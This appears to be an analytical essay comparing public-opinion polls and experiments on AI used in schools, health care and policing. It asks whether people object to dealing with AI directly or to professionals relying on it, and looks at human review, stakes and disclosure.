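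Her criticism weakens the finding on teachers more than the finding on pupils. Participants were already uneasy about children using AI when they had seen only an introductory video on what AI is and why it matters, so the later talks on AI in schools did not create that unease. But their comfort with teachers using AI grew during presentations by people who mostly favoured it. Teachers themselves were less sure, and some of those Faculty interviewed doubted whether AI should take over parts of their job such as feedback, because they thought pupils learn partly through close contact with teachers.

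The organisers acknowledged that six hours was tiring, particularly for the pupils. People in the first workshop also struggled to compare three detailed scenarios for the future, so the organisers dropped that exercise from the other workshops.

### Marking in a British poll

A larger poll the following year found that support for indirect use depended on the task. YouGov asked 2,221 UK adults about AI in schools on behalf of Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which runs the exam board OCR. According to Schools Week's *Public divided over AI use in schools*, 59% supported teachers using AI for administrative tasks such as lesson planning, and 31% opposed it. Most opposed teachers using AI to mark coursework, with 27% in favour and 62% against, according to Tes' *Most adults are against teachers using AI to mark coursework* (2025).

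Teachers operate the AI in both lesson planning and marking, and pupils never deal with it, yet support for the two uses differs by 32 points. Opinion on pupils' own use also varied widely. Respondents split almost evenly on pupils using AI to improve punctuation and grammar (46% for, 44% against), while 89% told YouGov that using it to complete a whole assignment was unacceptable, The Independent reported. From least to most opposed, the four uses are lesson planning by teachers, grammar help for pupils, marking by teachers and whole assignments by pupils, so uses in which pupils deal with the AI directly alternate with those in which they don't.

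Respondents' two biggest concerns were AI errors and less human interaction, and marking coursework raises both. Coursework often counts towards a qualification, so a mistake can lower a pupil's grade. In England the pupil's own teacher usually marks it, and a teacher who leaves the marking to AI no longer reads the work. The poll therefore doesn't show whether people objected to the risk to grades or the loss of the teacher's attention. The published question also didn't make clear whether the teacher would check the mark. The English workshop participants had accepted AI marking of class tests, but they had spent hours discussing it and expected a teacher to review the results.

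More women than men opposed AI marking (67% compared with 57%). Cambridge had an interest in the wider subject because OCR sets coursework, and its chief executive used the results to argue for keeping coursework. It is harder to see how that interest would have biased the answers on marking.

### An American poll with the order reversed

PDK International, an American association for educators, has polled the public about schools every year since 1969. In 2024 and 2025, it asked about the same four uses of AI. It published the results in *2024 PDK Poll* (2024) and *CTE Programs, Student Belonging, School Safety, and Addressing Teacher Shortages are Priorities* (2025).

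| Use of AI | Direct or indirect use | Support in 2024 | Support in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring students | Direct | 65% | 60% | −5 |
| Having students practise standardised tests | Direct | 64% | 54% | −10 |
| Preparing lesson plans for teachers | Indirect | 62% | 49% | −13 |
| Students preparing homework | Direct | 43% | 38% | −5 |

Support for AI lesson planning was surprisingly low in 2025, ranking third among four uses of AI and 11 points behind tutoring. PDK International's *2025 PDK Poll Questions* (2025) gives the wording as "to prepare lesson plans for teachers to review and use". Pupils never deal with the AI, a professional checks its work, and a dull lesson plan does little harm. If people mainly wanted AI kept in professional hands, this should have been the most popular use.

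That gap is too large to be chance. The 2025 poll had 1,005 respondents and a margin of error of 3.9 points. The margin on the difference between tutoring and lesson plans would be about 5.5 points ($3.9 \times \sqrt{2}$) if people's answers on the two were unrelated, and smaller if people who liked one tended to like the other. In 2024 tutoring led by only 3 points, which is within the margin. So Americans rated the two uses about equally in 2024 and preferred tutoring, the direct use, in 2025.

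The fall between the two years is harder to interpret because PDK changed its method. The 2024 respondents belonged to an online panel that Ipsos had recruited by random selection of addresses (PDK International, *PDK Poll of the Public's Attitudes Toward the Public Schools*, 2024). In 2025 interviewers telephoned people (Hendron, *PDK Poll of the Public's Attitudes Toward the Public Schools*, 2025), who may well answer differently when a stranger reads the question aloud. The margin of error on a change between the two polls is about 5 points, so the drops for tutoring and homework, which are no bigger than that, could be due to chance. The drops for lesson plans and practice tests are bigger, but some of each may come from the new method.

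One researcher suggested in The Hill's *Parents losing trust in AI as schools ramp up usage* (2025) that parents had probably seen some of what teachers produce with AI. Some may have, but this can't explain much of the fall, because PDK asked adults in general, and only about 20% of American adults are parents of public school pupils. For these parents alone to lower the total by 13 points, their support would have had to drop by 65 points, from 66% to almost nothing.

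Most people didn't feel strongly about any of these uses of AI. In 2024, only 12% or 13% strongly supported using it for tutoring, lesson planning or practice tests. *Americans Grow More Skeptical of AI in K-12 Schools, Poll Finds* (Prothero, 2025) quotes the political scientist Jonathan Collins, who saw the same pattern in 2025 and thought opinions could still shift. PDK does not seem to have published a poll in 2026. In May 2026, *Poll Points* (2026), from PDK's magazine Kappan, was still analysing the 2025 results.

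### What parents said in 2026, and who paid to ask them

Other organisations polled parents in 2026, and several were campaigning at the time. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, objects to classrooms becoming "labs for technological experiments" on children. It had YouGov survey 2,000 American parents in July, before New York City barred AI from its classrooms up to eighth grade. In *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026), 75% supported pausing the introduction of AI into schools and 25% opposed it. The reported figures include no undecided parents. *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools* (Terry, 2026) reported a poll for the conservative magazine National Review in which 56% of parents wanted schools to block pupils' use of AI entirely.

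The National Parents Union, an advocacy group whose slogan is "Protect and prepare", reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It paid the polling firm Echelon for a survey in September 2026. *Survey*, Rubin's article about the poll for the news site EdSurge, reports that 77% of parents wanted public schools to teach pupils to use AI tools effectively. If that figure and the 75% for a pause both held for the same group of parents, at least 52% would want both policies. The two are compatible, since a school can teach children about AI without using it in other lessons. But many parents were probably just agreeing with whichever sensible-sounding proposal they heard.

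National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026) also overstates the case against bans. It argues that hardly anyone wants a ban, on the grounds that only 1% of parents want zero screen time. But that question, in the May and June questionnaire, was about screens in general and went only to parents who already wanted a daily limit. In the later poll, parents split 46% to 41% on whether AI helps or hurts.

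EdChoice, which campaigns for parents' right to choose schools, found more support for AI. In its June poll, 60% of parents supported AI in classrooms, up five points since November, according to Beecher Local's *Survey* (2026). Among private school parents, 77% favoured letting their own child use it for schoolwork, compared with 53% of public school parents.

The most even split came from *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI but Worry About Impacts* (2026), by the research organisation Child Trends, which surveyed a random sample of 720 parents of 12- to 18-year-olds in December 2025. Of these parents, 34% expected AI to improve the quality of their child's education in the long run, 36% expected it to do harm and 17% didn't yet know. Cheating was the most common top concern, named by more than a quarter of parents, ahead of data privacy and weaker connections with teachers. GBH's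 *Poll shows most Mass. K-12 students have used AI for schoolwork* (2026) likewise reports that a large majority of Massachusetts parents thought using AI was sometimes cheating. English parents in 2024 also worried about plagiarism, but put more weight on contact with teachers.

Most of these questions asked about "AI in schools" without separating teachers' use from pupils' use. National Parents Union (2026) did separate them, in a survey of 1,527 public school parents in May and June. It found that 88% wanted schools to tell parents if their child would be using AI, and 84% wanted schools to disclose whether and how staff used it, for example in grading or lesson plans. Parents can want to know about something without objecting to it, but if they regarded teachers' use as a private professional matter, the second figure should have been much lower.

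Two more sponsored surveys found similar views on who should be in charge. IBM, which sells AI systems, paid for Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), in which 77% of parents thought they should be involved in how schools teach their children about AI, but only 20% said they had clear guidance on how schools were doing it. *Americans Are United Against the Tech Takeover of Public Schools* (2026), from the Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, found that 77% of voters wanted clear government rules for technology in schools.

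British parents have also worried about what AI does to teachers. In a Survation poll that unions publicised in the NEU's *Parents back unions' urgent call to make education staff central*, 53% had concerns about AI in schools. One of the main concerns, at 44%, was reduced teacher autonomy and professional judgement, which is a worry about indirect use. The topic suited the unions, which want staff to have more say over AI. Even so, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) reported in its analysis of parent polling that 47% thought AI would enhance teaching and support, while 23% thought it would diminish them.

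Parents have also had time to get used to AI since the English workshops. Few workshop participants in early 2024 had knowingly used a chatbot often. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed American parents of teenagers in autumn 2025 and found that 55% had heard a lot about chatbots and 4% had heard nothing.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from whether the question describes AI or the teacher as doing the work. PDK asked Americans about AI preparing lesson plans that the teacher would review, and 49% were in support. YouGov asked Britons about teachers doing the task with AI's help, in a question that classed planning as "admin", and 59% were in support. The two countries may differ, but the English parents who became more comfortable when they saw the word "assisting" suggest that phrasing matters. Phrasing can't explain the fall in American support, because PDK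 asked the same question in both years.

"Tutoring" also covers different things. PDK asked about tutoring "via interactive computer applications", which could describe the maths practice programs that many pupils already use. The English participants considered a personal tutor chatbot, which made them think of customer service. Tutoring is also popular in general. In a National Parents Union survey question that did not mention AI, 85% of parents called expanding access to tutoring a good use of taxpayers' money. Most children would have a tutor in addition to their teachers, so a respondent can welcome an AI tutor without imagining that a teacher will lose a job.

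People also answer telephone polls before they have thought about the drawbacks. English participants liked the idea of an AI tutor but became less keen as they considered the data it would need. In PDK's 2025 poll, 68% of parents did not support giving a school district's AI software access to their child's data, such as grades and personal information. An AI tutor that adapts to a child needs at least some of this data. Support for tutoring would probably have been lower if the question had mentioned that.

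Doubts about teachers' effort may explain why lesson planning polled so badly. People see planning and marking as a large part of a teacher's job, and some may think AI lets teachers get out of them. Parents in the English workshops often assumed that technology makes people lazy, and one asked, "What will the teacher be doing with the saved time?" The evidence for this explanation is thin because none of the polls included a question about it, and there is some evidence against it. Support for AI lesson planning fell to 49% in the 2025 poll, but 64% of Americans in the same poll said that teachers in their community were paid too little, which people who suspect teachers of slacking would be unlikely to say.

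A broader version of the idea fits the poll results better. People may object when AI does work that a particular person is supposed to do, whether a teacher or a pupil. This would explain why British adults rejected both AI marking and AI coursework. It also fits an earlier American poll, in which National Parents Union (2025) found that 56% of parents saw a positive effect in AI tutoring and 53% in initial feedback on homework, but only 36% in help with writing essays. Pupils use AI directly in all three cases, but tutoring and feedback leave the work to the child, while help with an essay may do some of it for them.

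Whose work the AI does doesn't explain every finding. The English participants were happy for AI to write lesson plans and mark classwork, which are plainly the teacher's job, as long as the teacher stayed in charge. In the United States, support for AI practice tests fell by 10 points, although practice tests don't do anyone's work for them. Using AI to mark an exam is also seen as worse than using it to mark a class test, and the stakes are still the best explanation for that.

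A vignette experiment could separate these explanations. Some respondents would read about an AI tutor that gives every pupil an extra hour of tutoring a week, and others about one that replaces an hour with the teacher. The descriptions would also vary whether a teacher reads the transcripts and whether the tutor's assessment counts towards a final grade. If people object to pupils using AI directly, in itself, the extra hour should be nearly as unpopular as the replacement. The polls suggest it would be much more popular.

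## Health care: doctors using AI and patients using AI

*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey that asked 3,488 American adults which health care tasks they would be willing to give to AI. For each of eight tasks, respondents could accept AI working alone, accept it if a person did the final review, or want it to have no part. Pew used a random sample with a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the figures are more reliable than those from most of the school polls.

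### Translation and insurance claims

The most popular use was translating for a patient, which 78% of respondents were open to. That includes 52% who wanted a person to review the translation and 26% who would leave it to the AI. Another 12% wanted no AI. Solid majorities also accepted AI for scheduling appointments, and about half or more accepted it, with human review, for analysing scans and lab tests or explaining the results. Fewer were open to AI for diagnosis, and openness was lowest for decisions on insurance claims, where 46% wanted no AI and 5% would let it decide alone.

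Direct contact with the AI cannot explain this order. A patient who needs a translator speaks to the doctor and hears the replies through the machine, while a patient whose insurer uses AI to decide a claim sees only a letter. If people mainly objected to dealing with AI themselves, they would have preferred the insurer's system.

Human review does not explain the difference either, because Pew offered that option for both tasks. The stakes are also high in both cases, since a mistranslated dose can do as much harm as a refused claim. Trust in whoever runs the system explains the difference better. An insurer saves money when it refuses a claim, while a doctor gains nothing from a bad translation. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), a summary on a New York regional news site, reports that at least half of respondents had little or no confidence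 in how insurance companies would handle health care AI, compared with 25% for doctors.

The translation figure is limited because most respondents were probably judging a service for somebody else. Pew interviewed people in English and Spanish and asked about translating "for a patient". Respondents may also have pictured a clinic with no interpreter, where the alternative to AI is a relative or gestures, whereas insurers already employ people to decide claims. It is also hard to see how anyone would review a live translation, because a reviewer who understood both languages could interpret instead. Review makes more sense for a leaflet or a discharge letter.

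Openness to AI also varied with income and ethnicity. For prescription refills, 86% of upper-income Americans accepted AI, compared with 59% of those with lower incomes. For insurance claims, 65% of Asian adults accepted some role for AI, compared with 39% to 45% of White, Black and Hispanic adults.

### Wanting to know

In the same survey, Pew Research Center asked whether patients should be told when AI does a task and published the answers in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026).

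| Task | Patients should be told | No need to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing medical scans | 81% | 10% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% | 11% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% | 25% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% |

The more medically important the task, the more patients want to know if AI is used for it. Eight in ten want to be told if AI reads their scans, though they never deal with that software. A third don't care whether they are told about AI in a booking system, which may well talk to them.

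Gleeson (2026), in *53% of US adults feel they have no say*, reports that 46% were unsure whether anyone had used AI in their care and 53% felt they had little or no control over its use. In the psychometric paradigm, that makes a doctor's AI both an involuntary and a poorly understood hazard, even though a trusted professional operates it.

### Discomfort with a doctor's AI

Pew asked people how they would feel if their own health care provider relied on AI in diagnosing and treating them. Patients would then encounter AI indirectly, through the professional they trust most. In response, 60% said they would be uncomfortable, 30% said they would be comfortable and 10% weren't sure. Men were more comfortable than women (36% against 24%), as were people with higher incomes compared with those with lower incomes (43% against 22%).

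A Gallup poll seems to contradict this. *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools* (Heath, 2026), an article about the Pew survey on the trade site Healthcare Dive, described patients as uncomfortable with AI diagnosis even with a human involved. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026), published on the same site nine days later, reported Gallup's finding that over half of Americans were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, as long as a clinician could review and override them.

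Gallup asked about AI that made the decisions, a bigger role than in Pew's question, where a doctor only relied on it. But Gallup mentioned that the clinician could overrule the AI, while "relied on" suggests a doctor who accepts whatever it produces. Most likely, people want someone competent to be able to reject the AI's decisions. That power is still less than human review in the ICO's sense, and patients who were comfortable with Gallup's version may have assumed that the doctor would check each decision.

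The difference matters in practice because US federal health agencies are testing AI in patient care that physicians usually handle, according to KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026).

People also worry that doctors' use of AI would harm their relationships with patients. In the Pew survey, 47% expected AI to make relations between patients and providers worse, and 10% expected it to make them better. This fear of losing human contact applies whether or not patients use the software themselves. More respondents expected AI to improve access to care (31%) than to worsen it (20%). They were split on whether patients' health would improve (37%) or get worse (36%).

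In Pew's 2022 survey, 60% were already uncomfortable, so that share has not changed over four years of rapidly improving AI. The share expecting worse relations with providers fell from 57% to 47%, but the drop may not be real. In 2026 Pew let respondents say they were unsure, and between 22% and 32% did so on five questions about the effects of AI, whereas the published 2022 answers add up to nearly 100% without any unsure responses. Concern about the security of health records rose from 37% to 51% despite the extra option, so the public probably has become more worried about that.

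### The same advice under three labels

Unlike a poll, a vignette experiment can show whether people dislike the advice a doctor's AI produces or only the idea of a doctor using AI. To do this, it must keep the advice identical and change only the stated source.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde, 2024) reports two studies with 2,280 participants in total. Participants read scenarios in which a patient asks a medical question online and gets an answer. Everyone read the same answers, but a third of the participants were told that a physician had written them, a third that AI had, and a third that a physician had worked with AI. Participants then rated how reliable, understandable and empathetic the advice was, and how willing they would be to follow it.

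People who believed that AI had written the advice found it less reliable and less empathetic than people who believed a physician had, and they were less willing to follow it. Advice attributed to a physician working with AI also scored lower on all three measures than advice attributed to a physician alone. This suggests that people object to indirect use of AI as well as to dealing with a machine themselves. How understandable people found the advice didn't depend on the label, which suggests that they were reading the text and not just marking everything down.

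But the participants were reading about other people's medical problems. Someone with their own rash might care more about getting an answer and less about who wrote it. The label "physician with AI" was also ambiguous. It could mean a careful doctor who looked something up, or one who pasted a question into a chatbot and signed the result.

### Doctors who say they use AI

In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the same researchers then showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a family doctor. One version did not mention AI. The other three added a statement that the doctor used AI for administration, for diagnosis or for treatment. Participants rated the doctor from 1 to 5 on competence, trustworthiness and empathy, and said how willing they would be to make an appointment.

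The doctors who used AI, even only for administration, got lower ratings on all four. The differences were small, generally a few tenths of a point on the five-point scale, and smallest for administration. Reis and colleagues argue that small losses of trust still matter in medicine, since patients who trust their doctor tend to report better results from treatment.

People in the experiment marked down a doctor for something that solid majorities accepted in the Pew survey, but the two studies measured different things. Pew asked whether people were open to AI doing a task, while the experiment measured whether mentioning AI made a doctor less attractive than one who didn't mention it. A patient can be content for a surgery to book appointments with AI and still prefer a doctor whose advertisement doesn't mention it. The result may also be partly due to the advertising, since most family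 doctors don't advertise their office software and a reader might wonder why this one did.

In 2007, before today's chatbots, Hal Arkes, Victoria Shaffer and Mitchell Medow found that people thought less of a doctor's diagnostic ability if the doctor used a computer program to help with the diagnosis. Shaffer and colleagues (2013), in *Why do patients derogate physicians who use a computer-based diagnostic support system?*, tested whether this was because the doctor had needed help. People rated a doctor who used a computer aid lower than one who diagnosed alone, but they did not mark down a doctor who asked an expert colleague.

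People seem to think a doctor who asks a colleague for help is showing good judgement, while one who asks a computer is handing over part of the job. This resembles the British reaction to AI marking, which was also about a professional's own work. If this interpretation is right, a rule that lets only professionals use AI could protect patients from errors but also make people respect those professionals somewhat less.

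### When the penalty shrinks

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found that people were less willing to use medical services from a computer than from a human provider, even when they believed the two were equally accurate. This was partly because they worried that a machine would overlook what was particular about them. They were no longer reluctant when a human provider made the decision and AI only supported it.

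The 2019 finding conflicts with the 2024 result, in which a physician's involvement did not overcome people's doubts about the advice. The results may differ because Longoni and colleagues told participants that the human made the decision, whereas "physician with AI" leaves the division of labour unclear. If so, both studies fit the Gallup poll's finding that people care who has the final say. Attitudes may also have changed between 2019 and 2024, by which time far more people had used a chatbot and seen its mistakes. No published study appears to have tested both descriptions on the same sample.

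A doctor's recommendation also makes people more willing to choose AI. Christopher Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, asked more than 2,000 Americans to imagine that they needed a diagnosis and could get it from a human specialist or from a clinic that used AI. Overall, 52.9% chose the human and 47.1% chose the AI clinic. The researchers randomly varied other details of the scenario. When the patient's own family doctor explained that the AI was more accurate, the odds of choosing it were 1.48 times as high. If 45% of a group would otherwise choose AI, that increase would bring the share to about 55%.

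The seriousness of the illness made no significant difference. Participants who read about possible leukaemia chose the AI clinic about as often as those who read about sleep apnoea. This counts against the idea that people want a professional in charge because the stakes are high. One possible explanation is that every version of the story included a family doctor, so no one had to rely on AI alone, even for leukaemia. Another is that stakes matter less than the school results suggest.

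Joanna Cavalier and colleagues (2025) studied a common form of indirect use, in which software drafts a clinician's reply to a patient's message. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system rated replies by clinicians and by AI. They preferred the AI drafts by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Telling them that AI had written a reply lowered their satisfaction by about a tenth of a point, which was less than the AI drafts' advantage.

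These results give doctors a reason not to disclose their use of AI. About eight in ten patients want to be told if AI makes a diagnosis, but doctors who tell them can expect to seem slightly less competent. Although the experiments did not test this, the penalty might fade if every practice had to disclose, because patients would no longer be comparing a doctor who admits to using AI with one who appears not to.

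### How many people ask a chatbot themselves

Most Americans are uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, but many use it for health reasons themselves. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults had used a chatbot by 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 34% of all adults, or about two thirds of chatbot users, use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons.

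| Reason for using a chatbot | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| To get health information quickly | 28% |
| To work out what is causing symptoms | 25% |
| To get information at little or no cost | 22% |
| To learn about treatments | 22% |
| To learn more about a doctor's diagnosis | 22% |
| To understand lab results | 20% |
| To ask about something uncomfortable to discuss | 18% |
| To decide whether to see a doctor | 15% |

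Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* describes an earlier Pew survey of 5,111 adults. Only 22% got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, while 85% got it from health care providers, so chatbots had not replaced doctors. Use may have grown since, but the later survey also listed eight specific reasons, which probably reminded people of occasions they had forgotten.

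Most people who use AI for health research seem to do so around a doctor's appointment. PBS reported a Gallup survey in which majorities of recent users had turned to AI before or after seeing a doctor. About seven in ten wanted quick answers, wanted more information or were curious. One woman in Alabama used AI after seeing an endocrinologist, to help her understand her lab results and the specialist's opinion.

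Of those who use chatbots for health, 47% find the information extremely or very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful. Fewer are comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, with 29% extremely or very comfortable, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too comfortable or not at all comfortable. That last group is about 9% of all adults, so using a chatbot for health does not mean someone is comfortable sharing health information with it.

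Adults under 30 are more likely than people aged 65 and over to use AI for their own health, but they are more pessimistic about its use in medicine. Among adults under 30, 44% use chatbots for health, while 45% expect AI in medicine to make patients' health worse and 31% expect it to improve it. Among people aged 65 and over, 17% use chatbots for health, while 26% expect AI in medicine to make patients' health worse and 42% expect it to improve it.

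These figures describe groups, so the young people who ask chatbots about their symptoms may not be the ones who expect harm. The two shares add up to less than 100%, so the two groups might not overlap at all. Among people who are more excited than concerned about AI, 60% use chatbots for health, but so do 21% of those who are more concerned.

### Why people accept AI that they choose

A Dutch experiment looked at whether the topic of the conversation matters. Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for health*, questioned 1,388 people in September 2025, using a panel drawn at random from the population register. The researchers proceeded as follows:

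1. They chose eight health conditions, some physical and some psychological, so that some would be easy to talk about and others sensitive. Anaemia was one of the less sensitive ones, and an eating disorder one of the more sensitive.
2. Each participant read two scenarios, one about a less sensitive condition and one about a more sensitive condition. In every scenario the person had already seen a doctor or psychologist, and then either asked a chatbot some follow-up questions or had it summarise a letter.
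3. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, the benefits and risks of using the chatbot, whether they would use it and whether they would share personal information with it.

The average intention to use the chatbot was 2.83 for the less sensitive conditions and 2.75 for the more sensitive ones. The standard deviation was about 1.1, so the gap is about 0.07 standard deviations. With this many participants, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to matter in practice. Sensitivity made no significant difference to how risky or useful people thought the chatbot was, or to what they would tell it.

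People's views of the chatbot mattered far more. A one-standard-deviation rise in perceived benefits went with a 0.51 rise in intention to use it, while the same rise in perceived risks went with a fall of only 0.16. In the German ratings of AI in general, usefulness also outweighed risk, but by much less. Perhaps people pay less attention to risk when they decide for themselves whether to ask the chatbot a question. The comparison is rough, because the German study measured approval and the Dutch one measured intentions. The affect heuristic could also partly explain either result.

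Beets and colleagues tried to keep the conditions comparable in severity, so their experiment tests the effect of sensitivity, not whether people avoid chatbots when a mistake could do serious harm. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare*, a less careful source, polled 1,000 adults in May 2026 on which tasks they would trust only a human provider to do, rather than an AI agent. Adjusting medicines came first, at 62.9%, and dietary advice was much lower, at 31.8%, which fits the idea that people want a human when mistakes could do more harm. But emotional support, at 54.8%, ranked above lab results, at 50.9%, and few people would consider a clumsy word of comfort more dangerous than a misread lab result. For emotional support, people probably want human contact for its own sake.

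In the Dutch scenarios, patients used the chatbot directly, but it did not replace any existing care. It came after the appointment, the patient started the conversation and could stop it, and the doctor was still there. Even so, the average intention to use it was slightly below the midpoint of the scale, at 2.79. People who said they would put many questions to a specialist were a little less inclined to use the chatbot, and people who preferred to look things up themselves were a little more inclined. For the first group, a chatbot is a poor substitute for asking a specialist, which they enjoy or at least value.

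People who distrust a hospital's AI might still use their own, and the obvious reason is that they chose to. They also get a benefit in return for the risk, such as an answer at midnight or a chance to discuss an embarrassing symptom in private. When a doctor uses AI, the patient can't see how much of the saved time or money reaches her.

Some patients may have little choice about using chatbots, though. For the 22% of adults who use them partly because they cost little or nothing, the alternative may be an expensive appointment or none. But people with lower incomes use chatbots for health less than people with upper incomes (28% versus 48%), which suggests that lack of money is not the main reason people use them.

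Choice also does little to protect patients from bad answers. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shruthi Shekar, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how well 300 people could judge medical advice. Participants could not reliably tell unlabelled AI answers from doctors' answers. They rated AI answers that physicians had judged inaccurate about as highly as the doctors' answers, and said they were likely to follow the inaccurate advice. Today's models make fewer mistakes than those tested, but readers in the study did not recognize the bad answers. People who mark down good advice when it is labelled as AI may still accept bad AI advice that has no label.

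## Policing: facial recognition, case work and AI that answers calls

Police forces use AI on people who never asked to deal with it, and some are starting to use it to answer people who call for help. CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers both uses. CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, surveyed 10,114 people aged 14 and over across the UK between April and June 2025, using an opt-in online panel run by the survey company Qualtrics. The sample was young, with only 12.9% aged 65 or older, compared with about a fifth of the UK population.

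CENTRIC measured how much people accepted and trusted each of 32 ways the police, border forces or courts might use AI, and how much independent oversight they thought each one needed. Overall, 61.3% supported police use of AI and 19.1% opposed it.

### Emergency calls, prisoners and uniforms

Acceptance was highest for identifying people who sexually exploit children and lowest for answering 999 calls, the UK's emergency line.

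| Use of AI | Direct or indirect use | Who decides what happens | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying perpetrators of child sexual exploitation | Indirect | The police | 62.4% |
| Identifying possible terrorists crossing the border | Indirect | The border police | 58.0% |
| Automating decisions on suspects and prisoners | Indirect | The AI | 29.3% |
| Taking 999 calls | Direct | The AI | 27.4% |

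The 35-point gap between the top and bottom rows is weaker evidence than it looks that people dislike dealing with a machine themselves, because the 999 system in CENTRIC's description "interacts with the caller and decides whether and when to dispatch response officers". Someone who rejects it may object to talking to an AI in a crisis, or may want a human to decide whether to send officers.

The figure for suspects and prisoners suggests that the decision an AI makes matters more than whether respondents expect to encounter it. In those scenarios, an AI grants or refuses bail, calculates sentences or rules on early release. Few respondents would expect to encounter such a system, yet acceptance was within 2 points of the figure for 999 calls and 33 points below the figure for finding child abusers, which is also an indirect use.

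Some respondents may have objected to the decisions themselves, though, and not to AI making them. Public First surveyed 1,041 adults in London in June 2026 (Walkden, *New Polling for the Police Foundation*, 2026), and 63% thought Britain wasn't tough enough on crime (Police Foundation, *Polling Headlines*, 2026). People who want prisoners to serve their full sentences would probably dislike a scheme to speed up early release even if judges ran it.

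One CENTRIC scenario could help show whether people object to talking to an AI or to letting it decide on the police response. In it, an AI takes calls to 101, the police's non-emergency number, and "interacts with the caller and provides advice to their queries", but doesn't send or withhold officers. The text of CENTRIC's public report gives no acceptance figure for this scenario. It can't be below 27.4%, the figure for 999 calls, which was the lowest of all the scenarios. If it is close to that, people probably do mind talking to the machine, and if it is close to 60%, they mostly mind the machine deciding.

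People can trust an AI that decides alone when its mistakes would not hurt anyone. The most trusted of all 32 uses, at 54.5%, was a system that notices when uniforms are running low, chooses replacements and places the order itself. Only 36.7% wanted independent oversight of it, the lowest share for any scenario.

CENTRIC also asked about trust in general terms, and 54.9% of respondents trusted the police to use AI to support their decisions, while 25.0% did not. Fewer (36.0%) trusted AI to make its own decisions on policing tasks, and 39.7% did not. The 19-point gap in trust is consistent with people wanting human review. But the first question was about trust in the police, whom nearly 60% of respondents trusted anyway, and the second was about trust in AI. Some of the gap may therefore come from confidence in officers rather than a wish for human review.

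### Case files and blame

Much police AI does work the public never sees. In its *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet*, the UK government promotes tools that let officers find key information in an investigation in minutes instead of days. In the CENTRIC consultation, 67.8% of respondents thought AI would make the police better at solving crimes, and 12.0% thought it would make them worse.

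Yet case work also produced the strongest demand for independent oversight among CENTRIC's 32 scenarios. Nearly two-thirds of respondents (63.7%) expected it for an AI that reviews the evidence and writes a summary, which solicitors then use to decide whether to charge someone. CENTRIC gives this as an example of AI making its own decisions in high-risk situations, but in the scenario a solicitor decides. Respondents may have seen that human review is limited here, because a solicitor who reads only the summary can't tell what the AI left out.

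Respondents worried most that the police would blame AI when something went wrong, and less about errors or bias affecting themselves. Many seem to have answered more as citizens thinking about how the police behave than as people who might one day have to deal with the system. Only 30.4% said that explaining and justifying the AI would give them considerable or very high trust, compared with 40.0% for effective accountability. Three quarters (75.5%) wanted a mandatory accountability process before the police deploy any AI, and fewer than 20% thought there was already enough accountability.

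CENTRIC recommended that the government tightly restrict or prohibit AI triage of emergency calls, along with AI decisions on sentencing and prisoner release. The consultation doesn't show whether the public would want the same limits on an AI that talks to a 999 caller while a human dispatcher decides, because none of the 32 scenarios included such a system.

### The same camera in different places

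In every scenario in the Home Office survey of facial recognition, the police operated the AI and nobody else had to deal with it, so contact with the AI can't explain the differences between the answers.

| Type of facial recognition | What the police do | Always acceptable | At least sometimes acceptable | Never acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | Compare a picture of a suspect with police images after a crime | 36% | 97% | 1% |
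| Live, for vulnerable people | Scan passers-by for someone whose welfare worries them | 31% | 91% | 5% |
| Live, for suspects | Scan passers-by for people on a watchlist | 24% | 88% | 8% |
| Operator-initiated | Photograph a person they have approached, to check who it is | 17% | 84% | 11% |

Operator-initiated facial recognition is the least accepted type, even though it is the one in which a professional is most visibly in charge. An officer with reasonable grounds for approaching someone takes the photograph in person. This suggests that people don't simply want a human between themselves and the AI. Respondents may have accepted it less because they imagined an officer stopping them in the street, whereas retrospective searches start from a crime and a picture of the suspect. Operator-initiated checks were also the least familiar type, and 34% of respondents had never heard of them.

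Place mattered even more. Asked where live facial recognition would be acceptable, 81% of respondents chose airports and 79% chose riots, but only 61% chose shopping centres and high streets, 44% hospitals, 38% schools and 37% residential streets. Its use in areas with a lot of crime was always or usually acceptable to 79%, compared with 36% for areas with little crime. These places differ in how likely the police are to find someone dangerous and in how private they feel, even though the technology and the officer who checks the match are the same.

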